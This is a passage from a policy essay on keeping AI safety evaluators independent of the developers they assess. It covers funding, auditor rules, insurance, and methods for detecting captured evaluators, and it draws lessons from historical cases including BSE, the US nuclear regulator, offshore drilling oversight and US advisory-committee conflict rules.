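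Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, so Meta can't easily sack a member who criticises it. But the first payment was meant to last six years, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board depends on Meta to top up the trust.

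### Rules for evaluators that developers still hire

Governments may take years to set up a compulsory fund. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues would combine their disclosure rules and cooling-off periods with standard terms for hiring auditors, so that a developer couldn't look for an auditor who accepts less access or a shorter test. Kalkar and colleagues add a rule from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricts the other services that accountants can sell to companies they audit. They argue that an AI evaluator shouldn't also sell advice on fixing the problems she finds, because she might be lenient with a developer to win the consulting work, or exaggerate a fault to create it.

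Developers could accept most of these rules now, at little cost. But similar rules failed in Gujarat, where limits on repeat business and the threat of losing certification did not stop auditors from inventing figures for the factories that paid them. The comparison may be too harsh, because AI evaluators get more public attention and some have donors whose support lets them refuse developers' fees. Brundage and colleagues themselves call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

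Brundage and his co-authors also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting board, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards, but the AI evaluation community would create the accreditation programme. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and Brundage's organisation, AVERI, promotes AI auditing. They know the work better than most officials do, but established evaluators would have a large say in who may compete with them, which was Stigler's worry about licensed occupations.

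### Competing regulators and insurers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would let private regulators compete. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the required safety results and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer has to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government can hold a regulator to account if its clients don't meet the requirements.

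*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, presents the case for this approach before criticising it. Legislators understand advanced AI less well than its developers do, and the technology changes faster than they can rewrite laws. Private regulators are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to keep their methods up to date. Competition could also weaken one expert group's control, because a newcomer with a different approach can win clients without persuading the established experts.

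Because developers are the clients, a private regulator can attract them with better methods or with easier ones. Banks once took their loan packages to whichever rating agency would give the top grade. The threat of losing its licence is supposed to stop a regulator from being lenient, but it works only if the government can measure safety. The government can count wrong medical doses or stolen accounts within a year, but it can't wait for a catastrophe to find out which regulator was too lenient. Assigning developers to regulators at random would remove the incentive to attract them with easier methods, and the regulators could then compete for future assignments on the quality of their work.

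The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk pays for the damage out of its own capital, so it has a strong reason to want an accurate assessment. It can charge careless developers more, and it doesn't need the government to specify how to test a model. An insurer also has no professional attachment to one theory of AI risk, and it will pay attention to common harms if they lead to successful claims.

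Relying on insurers works less well for very large losses. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million, so its premium will reflect about a hundredth of the expected damage. Raising the limit would help only up to the amount insurers could pay. Harms that victims can't prove in court would also have little effect on the premium.

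Developers could shop for insurers too. If five insurers make honest but imperfect estimates of the same risk, the one with the lowest estimate will tend to offer the cheapest policy, so a developer choosing on price will tend to pick the insurer that has most underestimated the danger. Insurers also seem wary of covering AI. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have been asking governments to rule on whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to want accurate evaluations, but they would still need someone to test the models. Such insurance looks most useful for ordinary, frequent harms, alongside publicly assigned evaluations of rare and extreme ones.

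### How to catch a captured evaluator

Whoever hires the evaluators, someone has to check their work, and different checks reveal different problems.

Inspectors can plant known faults in a model and see which ones an evaluator finds. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. Suppose inspectors plant ten faults that let the model help with biological weapons and ten that make it give wrong medical doses, and an evaluator finds nine of the first kind and one of the second. She is evidently skilled and willing to report bad news, but she tends to miss medical faults. If most evaluators had similar results, that would be direct evidence of the gap in coverage that critics of the field allege.

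Planted faults also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If the same evaluator found nine of the ten planted biological weaknesses and reports 18 genuine ones, the model probably has about 20, so she has missed about two. If she found only one of the ten planted dosing errors and reports one genuine error, there may be nine more. These estimates assume that the planted faults are as hard to find as the genuine ones, and ten planted faults of each kind is a small sample.

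The test has two weaknesses. First, changing a developer's model usually requires the developer's help, and its engineers might tip off an evaluator they like. Inspectors can avoid this by using a model that anyone can download and modify, although it will differ from the developer's best system. Second, inspectors will plant only the faults they think of. If they are all biologists, the evaluator in the example will pass with a score of nine out of ten. People from several fields should therefore choose the faults.

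Evaluators who know they are being tested will work more carefully than usual. Kalkar and colleagues recommend copying the proficiency tests that forensic laboratories take, and where possible mixing the test cases into ordinary work so that evaluators can't recognise them. Comparing results from these blind tests with results from announced ones is especially informative. If a team finds 90% of planted faults in an announced test but 60% in a blind one, it has the skill but isn't using it fully, perhaps because of a short deadline or a wish to please the client. Blind tests are harder to arrange in AI than in a laboratory that receives hundreds of similar samples. A new model from a large developer arrives with contracts, meetings and engineers, which inspectors would struggle to fake. They could more easily hide test cases in a large batch of transcripts or safety documents.

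Repeat evaluations don't require deception. One repeat can't show whether a mistake was honest, but a pattern over several can. If errors were equally likely in either direction, there would be only about a 3% chance that an evaluator's estimate of the danger would be lower than the repeat estimate in all of five cases. Results that cluster just below the level at which a developer has promised to add safeguards would also be suspicious, like the dust readings in Gujarat. But if both evaluators have the same training, they may agree and both be wrong.

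The share of reports that need back-checking depends on how many each evaluator writes. If each report has a one-in-five chance of being back-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one checked, while an AI evaluator who falsifies three has a 49% chance. Because evaluations of leading AI models are few and important, a government might repeat part of every one.

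Inspectors can also read evaluators' working papers, meaning their plans, test records, drafts and correspondence with the developer. These reveal tests that the evaluators ran but didn't report, and conclusions they softened after the developer commented. Inspectors wouldn't have to rely on evaluators to volunteer such changes, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face attack. Working papers are less useful for finding questions that nobody thought to ask.

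Kalkar and colleagues propose inspecting a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, those with the most serious consequences, and those that have drawn credible complaints. The random cases matter because an evaluator who misses a danger that nobody else has noticed will attract no complaints. An inspector would accept the work, ask for corrections or declare it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusion was unsupported would have to redo the analysis at her own expense, and she would get no new work after serious or repeated failures. Inspectors would need the right to see confidential material, because otherwise a developer could hide its influence on a report by marking its comments secret.

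## What happened when safety advice was separated from promoting an industry?

An inspector who reads an evaluator's working papers is of limited use if she reports to a ministry that wants the industry to grow. Governments have several times taken safety work away from bodies that also promoted farming, nuclear power or oil drilling. The fullest record comes from bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease.

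Government vets identified BSE in British cattle in November 1986. Cattle caught it from feed containing meat and bone meal, a protein supplement made from animal carcasses. More than 180,000 British cattle developed the disease. In people it causes variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which destroys the brain and has killed 178 people in Britain.

### A ministry for farmers and consumers

The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food looked after the interests of British farmers and, with the Department of Health, was responsible for the safety of the food they produced. News of BSE, a strange cattle disease, could ruin beef exports, and in the first half of 1987 the ministry's veterinary service forbade its staff to make the disease public. This slowed the collection of data, because vets who hadn't heard of BSE couldn't report it. The ministry did not ask the government's chief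 medical officer for advice until March 1988. Visibly sick cows could still be slaughtered for food until that August.

On the medical officer's advice, the government appointed a working party of four scientists, chaired by Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. The others were a virologist, a neurologist and a veterinary scientist. They were eminent and had no obvious reason to favour farmers, but none specialised in the group of diseases that includes BSE. They consulted specialists and relied heavily on the ministry's own laboratory, which had done most of the research.

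In its report of February 1989, the working party reasoned mainly from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for more than two centuries without apparent harm, so if BSE was scrapie in cattle, it would probably be harmless too. The working party thought BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. It also advised makers of baby food to leave out certain cattle organs, but did not propose the same precaution for other food.

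In June 1989 ministers went further than the scientists and announced a ban on using the brain, spinal cord and some other cattle organs in any human food. A ministry that simply served farmers would have had a good excuse to do less. But for years afterwards, ministers and officials cited the Southwood report as proof that beef was safe and left out its warning.

In 1990 the government set up a permanent Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), which included the specialists that Southwood had lacked. That May, after a cat had caught a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. Later that year SEAC considered the meat that machines strip from cattle backbones. It saw no need for new restrictions as long as slaughterhouses followed the existing rules, which required them to remove the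 spinal cord. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of cord still attached to carcasses. The specialists' knowledge of the disease wasn't enough to judge whether slaughterhouses would follow the rules in practice.

In March 1996 SEAC concluded that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new brain disease in unusually young patients. The government announced this the same day, and within a week the European Union had banned exports of British beef.

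### What the Phillips inquiry found

A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000. It did not find that the agriculture ministry had been captured. It concluded that the ministry had no policy of favouring producers over consumers, and that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials sincerely believed that the risk to people was remote, and they were so worried about causing panic that they campaigned to reassure the public. People felt betrayed when the reassurance turned out to be wrong.

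The inquiry found many other faults. Officials were slow to turn decisions into rules and did not think hard enough about how the rules would work in practice. They also failed to tell slaughterhouse and feed workers that the precautions might protect human lives, so many treated the rules as a formality. More than 40,000 cattle born after the government banned the infected feed in 1988 still developed BSE, largely because factories kept using the same ingredients in pig and poultry feed. Some of that got into cattle feed, and an amount the size of a peppercorn was enough to infect a cow.

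Phillips also criticised government departments for accepting the Southwood report without checking its reasoning. An attentive reader might have asked why babies needed protection from cattle organs and adults did not. The inquiry wanted departments to keep enough in-house expertise to understand and question a committee's advice. It also recommended that committees normally publish their advice and admit what they don't know.

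A columnist in The Independent disputed the verdict on motives, arguing that Phillips should have asked whether Conservative ministers' sympathy for farmers, many of whom voted for them, had influenced their judgement without their noticing. Such influence would be close to what Kwak calls cultural capture, and a finding that nobody intended to favour farmers doesn't rule it out. But it is hard to prove, and the ban on cattle organs counts against it. The embargo of 1987 is better evidence that the ministry's double duty did harm, because a body concerned only with health would have had much less reason to worry about exports.

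The choice of experts was a separate problem. Ministers first appointed eminent people who didn't know the disease. They also drew too little on Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish scientists and doctors, who might have noticed what the ministry's circle missed. In the London Review of Books, the bacteriologist Hugh Pennington wrote that these scientists and doctors had stayed on the edge of the affair despite their extraordinary expertise, because they worked for territorial departments outside the main ministries.

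### Five British members out of nine

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, took its scientific advice on animal disease from the Scientific Veterinary Committee. After the beef ban, the European Parliament spent eight months investigating how the Commission and Britain had handled BSE. According to Just Food, a trade publication openly hostile to Britain in its comment on the affair, the inquiry showed that five of the committee's nine members were British in the early 1990s. The chairman was usually British too, and so was the Commission official who took notes at the meetings.

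One country therefore had a majority of the votes, usually ran the discussion and recorded what was said. The Independent reported that the inquiry accused Britain of packing EU veterinary committees with British officials to push its case, and of pressing the Commission not to inspect slaughterhouses. An aide to the Commission's president, Jacques Santer, called the inquiry "pure theatre" and its criticisms unsubstantiated.

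An innocent explanation for the British majority is that almost all known BSE cases were in Britain, so most of the scientists who had studied the disease worked there. An EU committee without them would have repeated Southwood's mistake. But the British members relied on much the same data from one government laboratory, which belonged to the ministry whose rules the committee had to judge. If the data were misleading, all five British members were likely to be misled.

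Officials in Brussels had also trusted Britain for years. Jan Hanssen, a Commission official who had earlier represented the Netherlands on a committee of national vets, told the inquiry that he and his colleagues were convinced Britain had the best record in animal health. "That was perhaps an error," he said, in evidence quoted by The Irish Times' *MacSharry to appear at BSE inquiry*. His evidence clearly describes deference to Britain's high status, which did not require bribes or threats.

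Other evidence concerns political and commercial pressure. European Voice (1997), a newspaper on EU affairs (archived by European Sources Online), reported from a leaked draft that the inquiry's author, Spanish MEP Manuel Medina Ortega, accused the Commission of apparently putting the beef market before public safety. In the Parliament's debate, he cited the Commission's agreement to lift an embargo on British gelatine under the threat of British vetoes, according to Parltrack, a database of EU legislation. An official working with the inquiry told the newspaper that the Scientific Veterinary Committee's membership had changed after somebody submitted a controversial note. If that is true, someone may have removed members for unwelcome advice, but the claim comes from one anonymous person.

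According to The Independent's *EU to seek pounds 1bn refund from Britain over BSE crisis*, the final report accused both the Commission and Britain of misdemeanours and failures but did not allege a deliberate cover-up. Britain's ambassador to the EU rejected the findings. The committee's composition and the deference it received are strong evidence of expert-group capture. The evidence that capture changed the committee's opinions is weaker, because a British majority doesn't prove that particular opinions would have been different without it. Researchers can't recount the votes as they did for FDA decisions, because the committee met in secret and published no votes.

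### New homes for the advice

The European Parliament threatened to dismiss the whole Commission unless it reformed within the year. In 1997 the Commission moved its scientific committees on food and animal health from the agriculture and industry directorates to the consumer policy directorate. *Procedures are reformed after BSE criticism*, in The Irish Times, reported that the Commission also opened up the committees' work and announced 100 more food inspectors. Scientists could apply for seats on the committees and had to declare their interests.

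The new arrangement was soon tested. In July 2000 the Commission's main scientific committee concluded that cattle in Germany, Italy and Spain probably had BSE, although none of these countries had found a case in an animal born there. All three governments had an obvious interest in a different conclusion. Germany and Spain both found home-born cases that November, and Italy found one in January. Germany's health and agriculture ministers resigned. The committee also had better data than its predecessor in the early 1990s, so separation doesn't fully explain its success. But a directorate responsible for selling beef might have wanted to delay such a warning.

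In 2002 the EU moved the work again, to a new European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA's panels assess how dangerous a food, pesticide or disease is, and the Commission and the member states then decide what to do. This division lets people see when politicians go against scientific advice, and makes it harder for politicians to pass off a political choice as a scientific one.

EFSA was separated from farm politics, but its ties to industry soon caused trouble. In 2012 the chair of its management board, Diána Bánáti, resigned to take a job with the International Life Sciences Institute, a research body funded by food and chemical companies. The same year the European Court of Auditors found that none of the four EU agencies it examined managed conflicts of interest adequately, although EFSA's rules were among the more advanced. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate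 lobbying, reported that nearly 60% of EFSA's panel scientists had ties to industry in 2013 and 46% did in 2017.

These percentages come from a critic who defines a tie broadly, and they don't show that any opinion was wrong. EFSA replied that governments encourage university scientists to work with companies, so a strict ban would exclude many of the people who know most. It still tightened its rules in 2017. A scientist who has recently worked for or advised a company in a panel's field must wait two years before joining the panel, and private companies may supply no more than a quarter of a member's research budget. The rules cover money and jobs more thoroughly than they cover assumptions that panel members share.

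### The Food Standards Agency and the code for advisers

Britain moved food safety from its agriculture ministry to a new Food Standards Agency in April 2000, six months before Phillips reported. The nutrition scientist Philip James had designed the agency at Tony Blair's request. Its main legal duty is to protect public health, and it answers to Parliament through health ministers. It may publish the advice it gives to ministers, so an embargo like that of 1987 would be much harder to keep. The government merged the agriculture ministry into a new environment department in 2001. The agency has stayed separate from the department responsible for farming, although ministers have changed its duties.

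When the government presented the Phillips report to Parliament, it promised to look at the role of scientific advisory committees (Hansard, 2000). The resulting code of practice, published in December 2001, applies to committees in all departments. Under the code, members should declare their interests, committees should explain uncertainty and record dissent, and the secretariat should stay impartial. Most of these provisions address a fault in how BSE was handled. A committee that followed the code would have included the Southwood warning whenever it published the conclusion.

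But the code is guidance, and ministers still appoint the advisers. In 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt, who chaired the committee on the misuse of drugs, after Nutt said publicly that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs. Other members resigned in protest. The government responded with principles that recognised advisers' academic freedom, and it has revised the code several times, most recently in 2021. Neither the principles nor the revisions remove a minister's power to dismiss an adviser who has criticised the minister's policy. The government closed SEAC in 2011, when BSE had become very rare, and gave its remaining work to a committee on dangerous pathogens.

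### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. The conflict between these roles affected what the commission told the public. In 1965 it decided not to publish an estimate that the worst reactor accident could kill up to 45,000 people, because it feared people would misunderstand the figure. The estimate came out only in 1973. By then, critics no longer trusted the commission to judge reactors it wanted companies to build.

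Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Its regulators went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The regulator therefore began with a new mandate but largely the same staff.

Four years after the new commission opened, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. A similar valve had stuck at an Ohio reactor in 1977, and the operators there had made a similar mistake, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulator had made sure that operators at other plants learned from it. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator's work. It also blamed poor training and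 badly designed control rooms, which separating regulation from promotion would not have fixed.

The regulator and the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, are still separate in 2026, but their roles are less distinct. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well as its risks. The next month he dismissed one of its commissioners. Under another of his orders, the Energy Department approves some test reactors itself. A president can therefore bring promotion back into safety decisions without merging the two agencies.

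### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules on the rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began the largest offshore oil spill in American history. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would split up the agency because its missions conflicted (*Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, The Regulatory Review, 2011). One new bureau would lease the seabed, another would enforce the safety rules and a separate office would collect the revenue.

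The legal scholar Peter Jan Honigsberg agreed with the diagnosis in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). He wrote that the agency issued drilling permits in violation of its own regulations, granted hundreds of exemptions and let companies draft regulations to suit themselves. It also had a reputation for corruption. In 2008, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees had accepted gifts from energy companies and had sex with companies' staff.

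The policy scholar Christopher Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, doubts that dividing the agency addressed the main problem. He points out that the people in the 2008 scandal worked for a programme of about 50 employees that accepted oil and gas from companies instead of cash payments. They belonged to the revenue division and did not regulate rigs, so the scandal is weak evidence about whether safety inspectors were captured.

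Carrigan also shows that others besides the companies wanted more drilling. Between 1996 and 2009, staff of the Minerals Management Service testified at 41 congressional hearings other than budget hearings. Only one gave much attention to regulation, compared with 22 in the previous 14 years, and it mainly concerned drilling on land. Congress had waived payments on many deep-water leases to encourage drilling. In a Gallup poll early in 2010, Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those with the opposite view by 15 percentage points. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that modern rigs generally didn't cause spills.

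This is a serious problem for anyone alleging capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because their definition requires proof that the industry moved policy away from the public interest. If voters and both parties wanted the agency to put production first, the agency may have been doing what elected officials asked. Carrigan had questioned the capture story before, in *Captured by Disaster* (2014), a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. But a poll about growth and the environment doesn't show that people wanted rigs exempted from safety rules, and most of them can't have known about the exemptions. Honigsberg's examples concern safety directly, so they are better evidence of capture than the gifts. The public may well have wanted more oil while companies also got weaker safety rules than the public would have accepted.

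Carrigan's evidence on the effects of the reform is harder to rebut. He found that the split did little to change how the staff responsible for the three missions worked together. Interest in safety also faded fast. The number of hearings on regulation fell from thirteen in 2010 to three in 2012, and by March 2011 the Gallup gap in favour of growth had widened to 18 points. He suggests that a symbolic reorganisation can put off more drastic action until public opinion returns to normal.

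Most of the separation has now ended. In April 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would reunite the leasing and safety bureaus in a Marine Minerals Administration, and the Interior Department had completed the merger by mid-July (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Revenue collection stays separate (Mondaq, *Coming Full Circle*). Only three years before the merger, the department had strengthened the separation by moving safety oversight of offshore wind to the safety bureau (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*).

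The department promised to keep every safety rule, and the offshore industry's trade association said that two overlapping agencies had caused inconsistency and delay. An environmental campaigner quoted in AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026) called the reorganisation a handout to the oil industry. Leading Democrats asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). In August the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced that he was leaving for Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Halliburton had supplied the cement for the well that blew out in 2010. His move doesn't show that he favoured the company in office, but reorganising an agency doesn't limit where its leaders can work next.

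If Carrigan is right that the division changed little, undoing it may also change little. The spill record can't show whether the division changed much. American offshore operations spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years before 2010, and then one well released more than 40 times as much in three months. Judged by spills, the old agency would have looked safe until the day of the explosion, so 16 years without another disaster are very weak evidence of how well the agencies that replaced it work.

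### Staff, data and coordination

The main effect of separation was to stop agencies that promoted an industry from controlling what the public heard. Before it, the agriculture ministry could stop people from speaking about BSE, and the Atomic Energy Commission could withhold its accident estimate. The Food Standards Agency can now publish its own advice, and EU scientists could warn Germany about BSE without asking the officials who managed the beef market. The offshore case is less encouraging because its safety rules, permits and inspections depended on much the same people before and after the split. A right to publish may therefore protect AI institutes inside ministries that promote AI more than moving them out would.

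When safety work moves to a new body, the staff usually move with it. The Food Standards Agency grew out of a joint group of officials from the agriculture and health departments, just as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grew out of its predecessor. A new body can hardly avoid this, because it needs people who can inspect a slaughterhouse or a reactor from the first day. Kemeny's findings suggest that the old outlook can survive for at least four years. A government can speed up the change in outlook by recruiting leaders from outside, as Britain did when it made John Krebs, a zoologist, the food agency's first chair.

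Independent advisers may also depend on someone else's data. In the late 1990s a British laboratory began testing a pool of sheep brains to see whether BSE had spread to sheep. Early results suggested that it had, and officials drew up plans that could have meant slaughtering the national flock. In October 2001, days before SEAC was due to discuss the work, a DNA test by another laboratory found that the brains came from cattle. SEAC's independence from farmers would not have revealed the mistake. Britain avoided a disastrous decision because someone checked the samples, much as Duflo and colleagues sent engineers back to factories in Gujarat.

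EFSA faces this problem more regularly, because companies that want approval for a pesticide supply most of the safety studies. In 2015, EFSA judged that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, building on an assessment by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, which Germany had set up after its own BSE crisis. A later analysis commissioned by members of the European Parliament found that the institute had copied about half the text in its chapters on published health studies from the manufacturers' application. The institute said that reusing passages it agreed with was normal practice. Readers could not tell which judgements were the institute's own, although copying doesn't make a conclusion false.

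Since March 2021, EU rules have required companies to notify EFSA when they commission a study to support an application, so they can no longer quietly drop studies with bad results. EFSA publishes the studies, and in exceptional cases the Commission can ask it to commission new ones to check disputed evidence. An AI regulator could copy the notification rule, which would make evaluator shopping visible from the start.

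Dividing responsibilities between two bodies can also leave nobody in charge of some problems. In 2010 the British government moved policy on food labelling and composition in England from the Food Standards Agency to the environment department, but left food safety and enforcement with the agency. In 2013 investigators found horsemeat in products sold as beef. Mislabelled horsemeat is mainly a question of honesty, but it can also be unsafe if the horse had received drugs. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises government spending, found that the division had confused local authorities and businesses about who was responsible for what.

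Separate scientific bodies can also reach opposite conclusions. In 1999 the EU allowed Britain to export beef again, but France refused to accept it because its new food safety agency still saw a risk. The EU's scientists examined the French evidence and unanimously disagreed with the agency. The European Court of Justice ruled against France in 2001, but it could only decide whether France had broken the law. The law that created EFSA deals with such disputes more usefully. If EFSA and a national agency disagree on a substantial scientific question, they must either resolve it or publish a joint document that explains what they disagree about and which data are uncertain.

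## What have American rules on balanced committees achieved?

A government that moves scientific advice to a new agency still has to choose the advisers. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act has governed that choice since 1972 for most groups of outsiders that federal agencies set up to advise them. Congress passed it partly because companies dominated committees that advised on matters in which they had a stake. The Act has made American committees unusually open, but it has been much less successful at stopping officials from filling them with people who share their views.

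### What the Act requires

Before a committee can meet, the agency must file a charter that states the committee's purpose and duties and whom it advises. Most committees expire after two years unless the agency renews them. The agency has to announce meetings in advance, let the public attend most of them and keep minutes. A government employee approves the agenda and can end a meeting.

The rules on membership are less precise. A committee has to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and the functions it performs. Its advice must be its own, without inappropriate influence from any special interest or from the official or agency that picks its members. By including whoever picks the members, Congress recognised in 1972 that a government could capture its own advisers.

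A clear benefit of open meetings is that researchers could use the FDA's published transcripts to study how advisers with financial ties voted. But working groups that report to a committee instead of to the agency can usually meet in private, and they often do much of the drafting.

Balance has been harder to enforce. In a case decided in 1989, the consumer group Public Citizen complained that a committee on bacteria in food had members from the food industry but no consumer advocate. The complaint failed on appeal. One judge found the committee balanced enough, another said the Act gave courts no standard by which to decide, and the third thought the committee broke the law.

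The judge who saw no usable standard had a point, because the Act doesn't specify which kind of balance matters. A committee on AI might need a balance between developers and their critics, between rich and poor countries, or between people who fear extinction and people who worry about unfair hiring tools.

### Experts appointed as "representatives"

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that agencies were avoiding conflict-of-interest checks by wrongly classifying committee members as "representatives". Because a representative is there to argue for a group, such as farmers or oil companies, the agency doesn't review her for conflicts. A member whom the agency appoints for her own judgement is a "special government employee". She has to disclose her finances, and criminal law bars her from matters that affect them unless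 the agency grants a waiver.

Not reviewing a representative's finances makes sense for a farmer who speaks for farmers. But GAO found that some agencies appointed scientists as representatives of their field even when the agencies wanted impartial advice. A toxicologist with shares in a pesticide company could then advise on pesticides without any official checking her investments.

GAO also found that agencies often didn't ask candidates about their earlier public positions on the subject. An agency that doesn't know what its committee members think can't tell whether their views are balanced. The Office of Government Ethics later told agencies when they could use the representative label, but GAO warned Congress in 2008 that some might still be misusing it.

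An AI panel could easily repeat the mistake. Readers know how to treat the opinion of a developer's engineer who sits on the panel openly as the developer's representative, but if she sits as an independent expert, somebody has to check what shares she owns.

### Limits on conflict waivers at the FDA

In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to reduce the rate at which it granted conflict-of-interest waivers, in yearly steps, until it was a quarter lower in 2012. Supporters wanted the public to be able to trust advice on drugs. Congress removed the caps in 2012, after drug companies and some patient groups had argued that the FDA couldn't find enough specialists, particularly on rare diseases, and that empty seats delayed decisions.

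Many seats were empty, but the caps probably did not cause the vacancies. The FDA granted far fewer waivers than the law allowed, partly because it had tightened its own rules in 2008. Vacancies also continued long after the caps ended. Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026) describes the agency's nationwide search for new members, which began in September 2026. The caps may still have had an indirect effect if officials avoided inviting anyone who would need a waiver.

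Conflicts don't seem to have returned on at least one committee after the legal caps were removed. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, a 2025 research letter in JAMA led by Genevieve Kanter, counted the conflicts that members of two vaccine committees declared between 2000 and 2024. On the FDA's committee, 1.9% of members declared a financial conflict at an average meeting from 2016 to 2024, according to Medical Economics' *vaccine panel conflicts at record lows before RFK Jr. purge*. Other drug committees may differ.

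### Grant-holders at the Environmental Protection Agency

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President Trump, announced that nobody with a current EPA research grant could sit on its advisory committees. He said members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years. The case for the ban was that scientists who depend on an agency for money may hesitate to criticise it. This is a serious concern, because the 1972 Act requires agencies to protect advisers from the appointing authority's influence as well as from companies.

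But the ban exempted people who worked for state governments, and Pruitt introduced no matching ban on scientists funded by the companies that the EPA regulates. Suppose 20 scientists want to join a panel. Eight have grants from the agency, six have research money from regulated companies, and six have neither. Excluding the grant-holders raises the share of company-funded candidates from 30% to 50%. Excluding the company-funded scientists instead raises the grant-holders' share from 40% to 57%. An official can defend either ban as a conflict-of-interest rule, so she can choose the one that removes her critics.

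GAO found in 2019 that the share of university scientists on the EPA's main scientific panel, the Science Advisory Board, had fallen by more than 20 percentage points. The EPA had also skipped a step in 2018 when it appointed 20 people to that board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee without recording its staff's reasons for proposing them. Of the 74 financial disclosure forms that GAO reviewed, 17 lacked an ethics official's signature confirming that the member complied with the rules.

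The EPA also lost expertise in 2018, when it disbanded a panel of specialists on fine-particle pollution who had been helping the clean air committee. Pruitt and his successor had chosen most of the committee's members, yet in 2019 it asked the agency to bring those specialists back or appoint others with similar knowledge.

In early 2020 three federal courts ruled against the EPA. A judge in New York struck down the ban because the agency hadn't properly explained why it had abandoned its earlier policy. An appeal court in Washington faulted the agency for much the same reason. The First Circuit, the appeal court in Boston, held that judges may decide whether a committee is fairly balanced, although agencies can choose among many kinds of balance. By then the ban had been in force for more than two years, and the rulings did not remove anyone the EPA had appointed in the meantime.

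In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee and invited them to reapply. His defenders could cite the unlawful ban and GAO's findings. Two former members sued, arguing in part that the new clean air committee had nobody from industry, but a judge refused to block its work. In January 2025, days after Trump returned to office, the EPA dismissed both committees again and accused the previous administration of politicising them.

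Regan had the better evidence that his predecessor's appointments were flawed. But he could have kept the members whose appointments nobody questioned, and dismissing everyone made it easier for the next administration to do the same. The Act didn't stop either of them, because it doesn't protect members from dismissal.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, on who should receive which vaccines. By law, most private insurers must cover the vaccines the committee recommends without charging patients. On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members, citing conflicts of interest. He named the first replacements two days later.

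Kennedy had told senators that 97% of ACIP's members had conflicts. The JAMA letter traces this claim to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. The figure also appears in a 2009 report by the health department's inspector general, but there it is the share of disclosure forms from advisers on CDC committees in 2007 that had at least one omission. An omission does not necessarily mean a conflict, but the inspector general also found that the CDC had failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts for most of those advisers.

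ACIP's yearly rate of declared conflicts fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, according to the JAMA letter cited in The Sun's *Vaccine panel conflicts at historic low when Kennedy fired members*. Most of the declared ties were research support rather than personal income. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* reports that only one of the 17 members Kennedy dismissed in 2025 had declared a potential conflict. She had run vaccine trials and stayed out of discussions and decisions on the vaccines concerned.

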